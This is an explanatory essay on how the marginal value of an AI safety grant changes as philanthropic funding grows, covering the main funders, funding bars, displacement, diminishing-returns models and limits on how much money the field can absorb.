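# The marginal value of an AI safety grant as total funding grows

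## What marginal value means and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems through technical research, policy work and the training of people who can do either. AI companies and governments do some of this work themselves. Foundations and wealthy individuals fund much of the rest through grants to nonprofits and researchers. The *marginal value* of an AI safety grant is the good that one more grant does, given what donors already pay for. It can differ greatly from the average good per grant, and the difference tends to matter more as budgets grow. Philanthropic funders expected to give the field more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so estimates of a grant's value from two years ago are no longer reliable.

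### Ten projects and one budget

Suppose a funder has $5 million and ten projects to choose from, each costing $1 million. It estimates how many units of good each project would do per dollar and ranks them: 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. It funds the top five, which average 13 units per dollar. If a donor gives the funder another million, the money goes to the sixth project and does 6 units of good per dollar, which is much closer to the value of the last grant (8) than to the average. If the budget instead doubles to $10 million, all ten projects get funded, but the total good rises by less than a third, and the last million does only 2 units per dollar.

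Real funders don't have to fund every project on the list, because they can keep money for later or move it to another cause. They therefore set a *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they still approve a grant. With a bar of 4, the funder above would stop after eight projects and keep $2 million. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety and known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long worked roughly this way. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that an additional dollar should do about as much good in any of the organisation's funds, and that where it does not, money should move to the fund with the higher return. He calls grants far above the bar "inframarginal", and the first project on the list, at 20, would be one. Funders also change their bars. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*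 (2026) records that Coefficient halved its bar for global health grants that year.

*Room for more funding* is the amount a project can still use before its value per dollar falls below the funder's bar. Nonprofits often publish their own version of this number. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter that Balsa Research, a small group working on US shipping law, put out through its founder's blog. The group wrote that $250,000 would keep it running mostly as before, plus an editor, and that $650,000 would pay for as much growth as it thought realistic in 12 months. But a group can have uses for more money and still have no room for more funding in the funder's sense. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) explained to a reader why Coefficient left gaps in the budgets of groups it liked. One of his reasons was that some could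 put more money to good use, but "not above our ROI bar on the current margin".

The last three terms describe how one donor's giving affects another's. Say a private donor gives $1 million to the top project before the funder has made its decisions. The funder would have paid for that project anyway, so it spends its own $1 million on the sixth project instead. The donor meant to buy 20 per dollar but in effect bought 6. This is *displacement*, which people in the field also call funging.

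*Crowding out* is the more general case in which one funder's giving lowers what others give to the same project or field. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to global health programmes. A commenter under *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) suggested that GiveWell's other donors could give elsewhere for a year, since the gift covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to grant. Another commenter objected that this follows only if GiveWell's total is fixed, and that it might grant more if it had more money. *Crowding in* is the opposite case, in which one funder's giving raises what others give. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, on condition that other funders also gave $10 million.

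### Where the money comes from

The field had little funding until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019, though the 2019 figure comes from a different count, limited to donors in the effective altruism movement. By 2024 Coefficient alone was giving several times that.

Coefficient Giving's own yearly totals are the best-documented series. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security, and fieldbuilding, which means the training programmes, events and career support that bring people into the field. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

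In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would put scarce staff time into starting new organisations, which moves few dollars at first. By September Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its total. Anyone estimating the marginal value of a grant has to guess what the large funders will do next, and even the largest funder's guess about its own giving was off by hundreds of millions of dollars within half a year.

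Funders also commit money before grantees spend it. Coefficient Giving's grants include more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and 2028, so the amount of work done each year rises more slowly than the headline total.

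Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. On those totals, AI work also grew as a share of its giving, from about a third to about half.

Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, keeps the fullest list of the other AI safety funders and updates it every few weeks. The figures below come from the November 1, 2026 edition. Manifund says they are often best guesses from public information.

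| Funder | What it is | 2025, $m | 2026 expected, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
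| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds paid for by Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds shared by several funders | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
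| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Sum of rows** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The bottom row, calculated from these estimates, is roughly $0.57 billion in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. By the same calculation, Coefficient's share fell from about 72% to about 54%. Both results depend on how accurate the estimates are.

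Some money is counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, spread over three years, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly change the overall picture, which seems right because the affected rows are small. The two blanks for 2025 matter a little more. Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, an unknown part of it in 2025. If it gave all $30 million that year, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 69%.

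The rows also differ in scope. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of two public lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work is $351 million, which is more than the AI fund's list contains, so that list must be missing some grants. SFF's row also includes money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns about 86% of the 2025 money to AI.

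The 2026 column is a forecast, and individual rows have changed a lot between editions. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast $350 million from Longview by doubling the first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website. By November the forecast was $200 million, a target from hiring pages that Longview has since taken down. The SFF forecast rose from $30 million to $64 million after SFF published the results of its main round. Both editions total around $1.8 billion, but this is partly luck, because the addition of Astralis to the table offset much of the reduction in Longview's forecast.

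The figures in Manifund's grant database, Trace, are also uncertain. Manifund enters rough guesses for funders that report nothing and marks them as guesses. *Announcing Trace* says a guess is more useful than a blank. Trace lists $25 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million. Manifund also warns on its page about the database that AI does most of the sorting of grants by cause and may make mistakes.

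None of this changes the main finding that giving grew severalfold in a year. The central estimate is that it tripled, though the increase could be somewhat smaller.

### How concentrated the funding is

The evidence for the fall in Coefficient's share is weaker, because it depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's row in the table. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its term for work on biological and cyber defence, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. As of November 1 it had not published a list of recipients, and its $250 million in the table is an extrapolation. Without that row, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62%. The top three funders together still supply about 78% of the table's total, down from 89% in 2025.

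AI safety funding looks more diverse when counted by institution than by donor. Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and Tuna fund most of Coefficient's work. In 2026 Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of SFF's main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn paid for the other $34 million of SFF's round and is the largest named backer of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient's billion doesn't already include any of Moskovitz's separate gifts, about 56% of the 2026 total comes mainly from his and Tuna's fortune.

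These institutions make their own judgements about projects. SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on panels of part-time evaluators, who sometimes rank projects differently from Coefficient's staff, so applicants whom Coefficient rejects can seek funding elsewhere. But if Moskovitz cut his giving, several of these funders would have less to grant at the same time.

A fall in the value of AI companies could have a similar effect on nearly every funder. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked a handful of people about this risk before a strategy meeting in October 2026. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, as that of the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies plainly does. One respondent thought the chance of an 80% crash within two years was "not that low". Another wondered whether a crash would matter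 so much, since slower AI progress might also make the funding less valuable. Nobody in that exchange had a worked-out estimate, so their answers are better read as worries than as forecasts.

AI has become front-page news, but few large donors new to the subject have started funding safety work. The version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong reports that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The November table adds two funders missing from the summer edition, Astralis and GTR, which together account for about 6% of the 2026 total.

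### What the totals leave out

The table covers grantmakers and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and the computing power they use. It also leaves out the companies' grants to outsiders, many of which come as computing power or credits rather than cash. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in the UK. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. A dollar of credits is worth less to most projects than a dollar of cash, so adding the two would be misleading.

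Government funding is missing as well. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million, backed in part by companies and philanthropists, for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and NSF offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. Berger told Smith that the government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and he sees philanthropy as paying for public goods until governments are ready to take over. If he is right, government money does not yet replace much of what grants buy. That could change quickly, which would also change the value of the grants.

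Funders do not publish all their grants. Coefficient's public database lacks its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to the new alignment organisation Resolution. It also lacks the Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to their donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. Coefficient's 2026 figure comes from its own statements about what it will give and should include unpublished grants, but its 2025 figure comes from the public lists and does not include them. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from more complete counting.

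The missing grants cause a more practical problem for outside donors. Displacement depends on what a large funder has already decided, and a donor who cannot see those decisions may give to a group that is already fully funded. Muehlhauser raised this possibility with the reader who had named five groups in need of money, suggesting that one of them might have just received a huge grant that was not yet widely known.

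The table also excludes election money, although *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that donors concerned with AI safety have become a force in American campaigns. Many smaller funders are missing too, such as the Founders Pledge fund that put just over $1 million into AI risk in the first half of 2026. The largest omission is money that donors have promised but not yet given. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's 2026 share offering price. They have not said how much of it will go to AI safety.

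### Two claims about the next grant

Two beliefs about this money are common among donors. The first is that growth lowers the value of a typical grant, but whether it does depends on whether good projects appear as fast as money does. In the example with ten projects, where the list of projects was fixed, doubling the budget lowered the average value per dollar from 13 to 8.5 and that of the last grant from 8 to 2. If three new projects worth 18, 14 and 11 per dollar appear while the budget doubles, the average falls only to 11.9 and the last grant to 5.

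There is some evidence that they did in the years up to 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who founded Balsa, has helped SFF choose its grants three times. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found an abundance in 2024, and saw even more good ones in 2025, many of them growing beyond what SFF could support. Berger similarly writes in his letter that by early 2025 technical research no longer lacked useful directions, and money and talent had become the main limits. Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But both men are describing the time before the jump of 2026, and the field may not be able to use a second threefold increase.

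The second claim is that growth gives small donors an advantage in unusual projects. Scott Alexander made a version of it in *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on his blog. He wrote that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered", and that some partisan organisations and political candidates need small donors because they cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking funds, makes a different version of the claim, about independent researchers and early-stage projects that are too small for the large funders or unknown to them. Supporters of this view often cite Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 on $143,000 from four individual grantmakers, as *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts, and later merged into Resolution.

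One success chosen after the fact cannot show that such bets are worthwhile on average. Large funders may also pass over an unusual project because they reviewed it and judged it too weak to fund. And the gap may be closing, since BlueDot, with Coefficient among its backers, made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, most of them for a few thousand dollars. The second claim holds only if large funders leave good projects unfunded for reasons other than quality and small donors can tell those projects from the ones that nobody should fund.

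## How fast the value of the next dollar falls

How fast marginal value falls depends on how many unfunded projects are nearly as valuable as the funded ones. In the ten-project example, project values dropped quickly, so doubling the budget cut the value of the last grant by three quarters. A single number, η (eta), describes how fast marginal value falls in a simple model.

### From a list of projects to a curve

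Suppose all projects cost the same and their value per dollar follows a power law, so the number of projects worth at least v units per dollar is proportional to v^(−α). The exponent α measures how quickly projects become more common as the standard, v, drops. With α = 1, halving the standard doubles the number of projects. If 10 projects are worth at least 10 units per dollar, then 20 are worth at least 5 and 100 are worth at least 1. With α = 2, halving the standard quadruples the number, so the corresponding numbers of projects are 10, 40 and 1,000.

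A funder that starts at the top and works down to a bar of b has to pay for every project worth at least b. Since each one costs the same, total spending S is proportional to b^(−α). Solving for b gives

b ∝ S^(−1/α)

The last project funded is exactly at the bar, so b is also the marginal value. If marginal value falls as S^(−η), then η = 1/α. When the number of projects grows quickly as the bar drops (large α), marginal value falls slowly (small η). *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same connection between a Pareto distribution, which is a power law of this kind, and an isoelastic curve, which has a constant η.

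Adding up the marginal values gives the total good done. If η is below 1, the total grows as S^(1−η), and at every level of spending the last dollar does 1−η times as much good as the average dollar, or half as much when η = 0.5. If η = 1, which requires α = 1, marginal value is proportional to 1/S and the total grows with the logarithm of spending. Every doubling then adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds only as much as going from $100 million to $200 million did. If η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

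In 2021 Coefficient modelled GiveWell's returns with η = 0.375, and it later described returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default" (η = 1). Doubling funding lowers marginal value by 23% on the GiveWell curve and by 50% on the logarithmic one.

Coefficient also expected GiveWell's marginal grants to become less valuable as its budget grew. The 2021 essay *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* describes a possible fall from 10 to 7 times the value of giving cash to poor households. If the list of health programmes had stayed the same, that 30% fall would take 2.6 times as much spending at η = 0.375, but 1.4 times as much at η = 1.

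### Why logarithmic returns are the usual guess

The standard argument for η = 1 comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). He considers a problem with a fixed difficulty D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range of D should hold more than 30% of the probability.

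Suppose that D lies somewhere between x and y, and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance of having solved the problem once total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). It is proportional to 1/z, which is the logarithmic case.

Suppose a problem might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion to solve. Spending $100 million gives a one-in-three chance of solving it. Raising the total to $1 billion increases the chance to two in three, but the second third costs about ten times as much as the first. An extra $1 million adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success when total spending is $100 million, and 0.024 points, a sixth as much, when it is $600 million.

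Those are the chances before any work begins. A donor who arrives after $600 million has failed to solve the problem knows that D is above $600 million, so the remaining probability is concentrated in a shorter range. Under the Global Priorities Project's formula for this case, the next $1 million raises the chance of success by 0.059 percentage points, compared with 0.217 for a donor who arrives after $100 million has failed. The value of the next dollar therefore falls to 27% of its earlier level, compared with 17% in the first calculation.

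In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field with many problems. He assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty and benefit are unrelated, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. About as many problems then cost around $10 million to solve as cost around $1 million. Solving either group does about the same amount of good, but the harder group costs ten times as much. So again, each doubling of total spending adds roughly the same benefit.

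Researchers can't usually tell in advance which problems are easy. If they work on all of them in parallel, returns fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. This corresponds to an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that the slower fall is realistic, because it happens only as researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that are left, whereas in most fields more work leads to more questions.

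*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) reports some empirical support for the theory from data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. These are broad patterns, though, and they are weak evidence about what happens to a young field when its funding triples within a year.

The argument for η = 1 also assumes ignorance of a problem's structure, so anyone who knows something about that structure has a reason to choose a different value. People who use logarithmic returns often rely on the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Coefficient, for example, cited Cotton-Barratt's model for its default.

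### What a sixfold rise would do

Coefficient's yearly AI giving rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The table shows how a rise of that size changes marginal value under three values of η. The percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI safety.

| η | Marginal value after a sixfold rise, same pool of projects | Marginal value after a sixfold rise, pool three times as large |
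|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 17% of old level | 50% of old level |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% |
| 0.375 (Coefficient's 2021 value for GiveWell) | 51% | 77% |

The last column assumes three times as many projects at every level of value. A sixfold increase in funding then only doubles spending per available project, so marginal value falls to 2^(−η) of its old level instead of 6^(−η). The number of projects at every level would have to grow sixfold to prevent any fall.

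Growth in the pool of projects can matter as much as the shape of the curve. Logarithmic returns with a tripled pool leave marginal value at 50%, compared with 41% for the gentler curve with η = 0.5 and a fixed pool. Two people who agree about η can still disagree by a factor of three about the value of the next grant if one of them thinks that new researchers and organisations have kept pace with the money. But if most of the new projects are weak, the pool has more projects without having more of the best ones, and the last column overstates marginal value.

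It also matters whether S is yearly or cumulative spending. The table uses yearly spending, which suits work that must be repeated each year, such as running a training programme. Cotton-Barratt's models use everything ever spent on the problem, because a research result stays useful after the money is spent.

For AI safety the two measures give fairly similar answers, since most of the money is recent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates that the field had spent about $365 million by 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Adding Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 gives $533 million. Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 add $2.4 billion, bringing the total to about $3 billion, roughly five and a half times as much. These totals leave out 2023 and every other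 funder in 2024. If the missing spending came to $300 million, the cumulative total rose only about fourfold in two years, and marginal value at η = 1 fell to about 26% of its earlier level, assuming a fixed pool.

### Where a smooth curve is wrong

The model assumes that a funder can add money in small amounts, each doing less good than the last. Small organisations don't work like that. Suppose a research group needs $600,000 a year for a director, an office and computing power before it can do anything, plus $200,000 for each researcher. With one researcher, it costs $800,000 and produces 1.25 researcher-years per million dollars. With five, it costs $1.6 million and produces 3.1 per million, and the money spent on the next researcher produces 5 per million. The next dollar therefore does more than the average dollar, the opposite of what the curve predicts, and average output per dollar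 keeps rising until the group runs out of good hires or useful work.

Whole problems can have fixed costs as well. The Global Priorities Project considers a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that always costs 1,000 units. Spending less than 1,000 has no chance of success. In the opposite case, a slow but reliable method costs 100,000 units, but someone might find a faster one. Returns are roughly logarithmic at first, but the chance of success jumps as spending approaches 100,000.

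*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a related model, which assumes that making AGI safe takes some total amount of research spending. Its inputs include the median and standard deviation of this amount. If the most likely amount is far above what the field has spent, each extra dollar is worth more than the one before until spending reaches that amount, and less afterwards.

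Fixed costs probably matter less for AI safety as a whole than they did a decade ago, because the field can now cover them for many organisations. They still matter for new research directions and for countries with no safety organisations, where a few small grants may achieve none of what one larger grant would.

Projects also depend on one another, so ranking them one at a time can give the wrong order. A law that requires AI companies to test for dangerous behaviour does little if nobody has developed good tests, and the tests do less if no law or company policy requires them, so funding either one raises the value of the other. If two teams build the same test, each team's work is worth less. The Global Priorities Project mentions a harder case, in which nearly all the difficulty is in one part of a problem. Solving the other parts then looks like progress but hardly improves the odds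 of success.

Cook and Corlouer's model includes a parameter for how existing research affects the cost of new research. Existing research could lower that cost by opening up more questions that people can work on separately, or raise it because newcomers have more to learn and progress depends on a few hard questions. Cook and Corlouer set the parameter to zero, meaning no effect, with a wide range on both sides.

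### Which curves people have used for AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes the most explicit use of logarithmic returns. It compares AI safety with research on foods that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The AI part of its model builds on earlier work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

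Denkenberger and colleagues start with about 500 safety researchers in the field by the time dangerous systems arrive. They assume that doubling the total work would avert 3% of bad outcomes, so each of the 500 extra researchers would avert 3%/500 on average. With logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher averts about 1.4 times the average. They multiply this by 2.3, because one new researcher may draw in others, and divide by a career cost of $6 million.

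The paper's result is for an extra dollar "at the $3 billion margin", meaning after the field has already spent $3 billion. That total equals 500 careers at $6 million each. The paper calls it conservative because donors had already pledged over $1 billion. A companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, uses the same margin.

By the rough count above, philanthropic commitments will reach $3 billion around the end of 2026. At the 2026 rate they would double again in less than two years, so anyone who uses these papers to value a grant in 2027 should recalculate with a higher total. At η = 1, doubling the total halves the marginal value. The uncertainty in the 3% estimate of how much good the work does matters far more than the choice between plausible curves, since Denkenberger and colleagues give it a range from 0.1% to 10%. This uncertainty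 cancels out when estimating only how much less a dollar does now than it did two years ago.

Cook and Corlouer assume a gentler curve. In their model, funders buy either research or influence over how companies develop AI. Doubling a year's spending on research produces 23% more new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more influence. These figures correspond to an η of 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. If the pool did not grow, a sixfold rise in yearly spending would therefore cut the marginal value to 29% of its old level for research and 24% for influence. Cook, who chose the values of η, gives ranges of 0.4 to 0.9 for research and 0.5 to 0.9 for influence.

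Cook acknowledges that the grounds for these numbers are thin. He writes that he thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". For influence, he reasons that a person who builds up the AI safety community costs about $100,000 a year, while investing in AI companies to influence their decisions might cost $100 million a year. He takes this wide range of costs as a sign that returns diminish steeply.

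The model also includes an S-shaped curve. Extra research and influence do little for the chance of a good outcome when the field is badly prepared, a lot in the middle range, and little again when it is nearly ready. Cook and Corlouer report that their measure of success, a probability discounted for delay, is 0.04 with $40 million, 0.09 with $400 million, 0.32 with their best guess of $4 billion, and 0.67 with $40 billion. Each doubling of funding adds about 1.4 percentage points in the lowest of these ranges, about 7 in the middle one and about 11 in the highest. With logarithmic returns, every doubling would add the same amount, so at low funding the value of a dollar falls more slowly than in the logarithmic case. It still falls, from about 13 points per billion dollars in the lowest range to about 1 in the highest. The S-shape slows the decline without reversing it, at least with these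 inputs, around 40 of which users can change.

The 2021 essay on small donors gives no number, but it suggests that returns probably diminish faster in work on the long-run future, which includes AI safety, than in global health. If so, the 0.375 used for GiveWell is too low for AI safety. The essay also predicts that the newer field will discover more good projects as it grows, which would slow the decline in returns.

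No published study estimates η for AI safety from data. Such an estimate would need a measure of what grants achieved at two or more levels of total funding, and a way to separate the effect of extra money from the effect of new ideas and people. For research, Cook suggests citations, researchers' output or votes on the Alignment Forum (a technical discussion site) as possible measures, but all of them miss most of what donors care about.

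### A measurement from medical research

Other sciences have better data on what a marginal grant does. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studies grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. It covers every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000, funded or not. Reviewers' scores largely determine which applications get money. Applicants just above the cut-off are likely to be about as good as those just below it, so a later difference in their output is probably due to the grant.

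A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that similar researchers without the grant published about 14 papers in that time.

An extra paper may cost far less than $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren say their result fits a competitive market for research funding, in which people who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If they replaced 80% of a $1.7 million grant, for example, the winners had only $340,000 more in funding, and the extra paper cost that much. The study measures the effect of winning a particular grant when other funders exist, which can be far smaller than the effect of the money itself.

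AI safety applicants have fewer alternatives than NIH applicants did, and a researcher rejected by all three of the largest funders may have to leave the field. Winning a grant should therefore make a larger difference than it did at the NIH, though that difference may shrink as more funders appear. The NIH result also covers only one cut-off, so it can't show how the effect of a grant changes as total funding grows.

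Comparing researchers who have grants of different sizes comes closer to showing how impact changes with funding. *Big Science vs. Little Science* compared scientists funded by Canada's natural sciences and engineering council. Those with more money had more impact, but funding explained at most 28% of the differences between them. There were hints that extra money made no difference below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the productivity of NIH researchers levelled off above $700,000 a year. Funders tend to give more to people they expect to do well, so these comparisons may overstate the effect of the money. They also concern individual researchers' budgets. If returns level off for each researcher, a field can get around that by spreading its money over more researchers, provided it can find them.

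## What limits how much money the field can use well

*Absorptive capacity* is the amount of money a whole field can use well in a year. It can run out while individual projects still have room for more funding. For instance, ten groups might each want to hire two more research leads in a year when only eight suitable people are looking for work.

Turning money into results takes several steps. A grantmaker finds and checks a project, a founder or director runs it, managers hire and supervise staff, and the staff need time and computing power to do the work. The slowest step limits how much money the field can use well. If grantmakers can approve $800 million of good grants a year but organisations can hire only enough people to spend $500 million, extra grantmakers will not help until hiring speeds up.

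### Where the money waits

Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. One of its former grantmakers guessed in March 2026, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating AI safety grants. Manifund's total for 2025 works out to between $9 million and $19 million for each of those people, and its forecast for 2026 to between $31 million and $62 million. Coefficient told applicants in spring 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, but it still had to extend the deadline because too few people applied.

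The number of grantmakers grows much more slowly than the money. Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks grew by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. Its AI giving doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026.

The shortage of grantmakers may be less severe than it sounds, because SFF's part-time evaluators study applications for only a month or two before directing millions of dollars. If they choose well, Coefficient could hire similar people. Coefficient's staff reply that SFF mostly chooses among the applications it receives, while they increasingly look for gaps in the field, plan organisations to fill them and recruit the founders, which takes far more time per dollar. They closed an open call for AI governance proposals to make time for this work.

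That reply explains why Coefficient needs more staff, but not why it couldn't use part-time evaluators for the simpler work. The former grantmaker regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay plausibly good enough proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them. The shortage seems to be of people whom a large funder will trust with its money, a smaller group than those who could judge an application competently. People recruiting grantmakers have a reason to stress the shortage, though unfilled jobs are fairly good evidence for it.

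Funders can partly make up for a shortage of grantmakers without hiring more. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Grants have also become larger, and Coefficient made most of its $20 million-plus catastrophic-risk grants in 2026. Checking a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long as checking a $200,000 one, so the shortage holds back small grants more than large ones.

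Once a grant is approved, the grantee needs people who can run the work. The training organisation Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists who can start projects, hire and manage. Beginners are easier to find. Kairos's research programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose. Programmes like this can add junior researchers within months. Research leads with eight years' experience can't be trained that quickly, so organisations have to recruit them from companies, universities or each other.

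Hiring takes time even when an organization has the money. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. Kairos grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 later that year and aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

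These groups are among the best funded in the field, so their growth probably overstates what a typical group can manage. If established groups can double in a year, the tripling of grants in 2026 must also reflect new organisations, higher spending per person or money for later years. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to expand.

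Computing power is the easiest of these inputs to buy quickly. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, but those grantees still need researchers who know which experiments to run.

### What raises capacity

Training is the most obvious way to add people. MATS, a research training programme, began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient's first grant to it was $250,000 in 2019. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

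That percentage doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. MATS admits 4–7% of applicants, and people who pass such competitive selection tend to do well without help. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the Coefficient team that funds such programmes, cites surveys and conversations suggesting that past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now working in AI safety. This is better evidence than alumni counts because it concerns the programmes' influence. But it comes from the programmes' funder, and people who left the field are less likely to be included.

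How soon trainees start doing useful work matters as much as how many people training brings in. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to reach that point. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people leave jobs or degrees to join the field. If that is right, a training grant can raise the field's capacity within a year. But the estimate covers only the top participants in each group, roughly the best tenth in SPAR, and Kairos was assessing its own programmes.

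Higher pay can attract experienced people, but some of the money goes to people who would have done the work anyway. If a funder raises a field's salary budget by 50% and competition for staff pushes pay up by 20%, the field employs only 25% more people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, to show that more US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. Most research spending is salaries, and the number of scientists hardly responds to pay in the short run.

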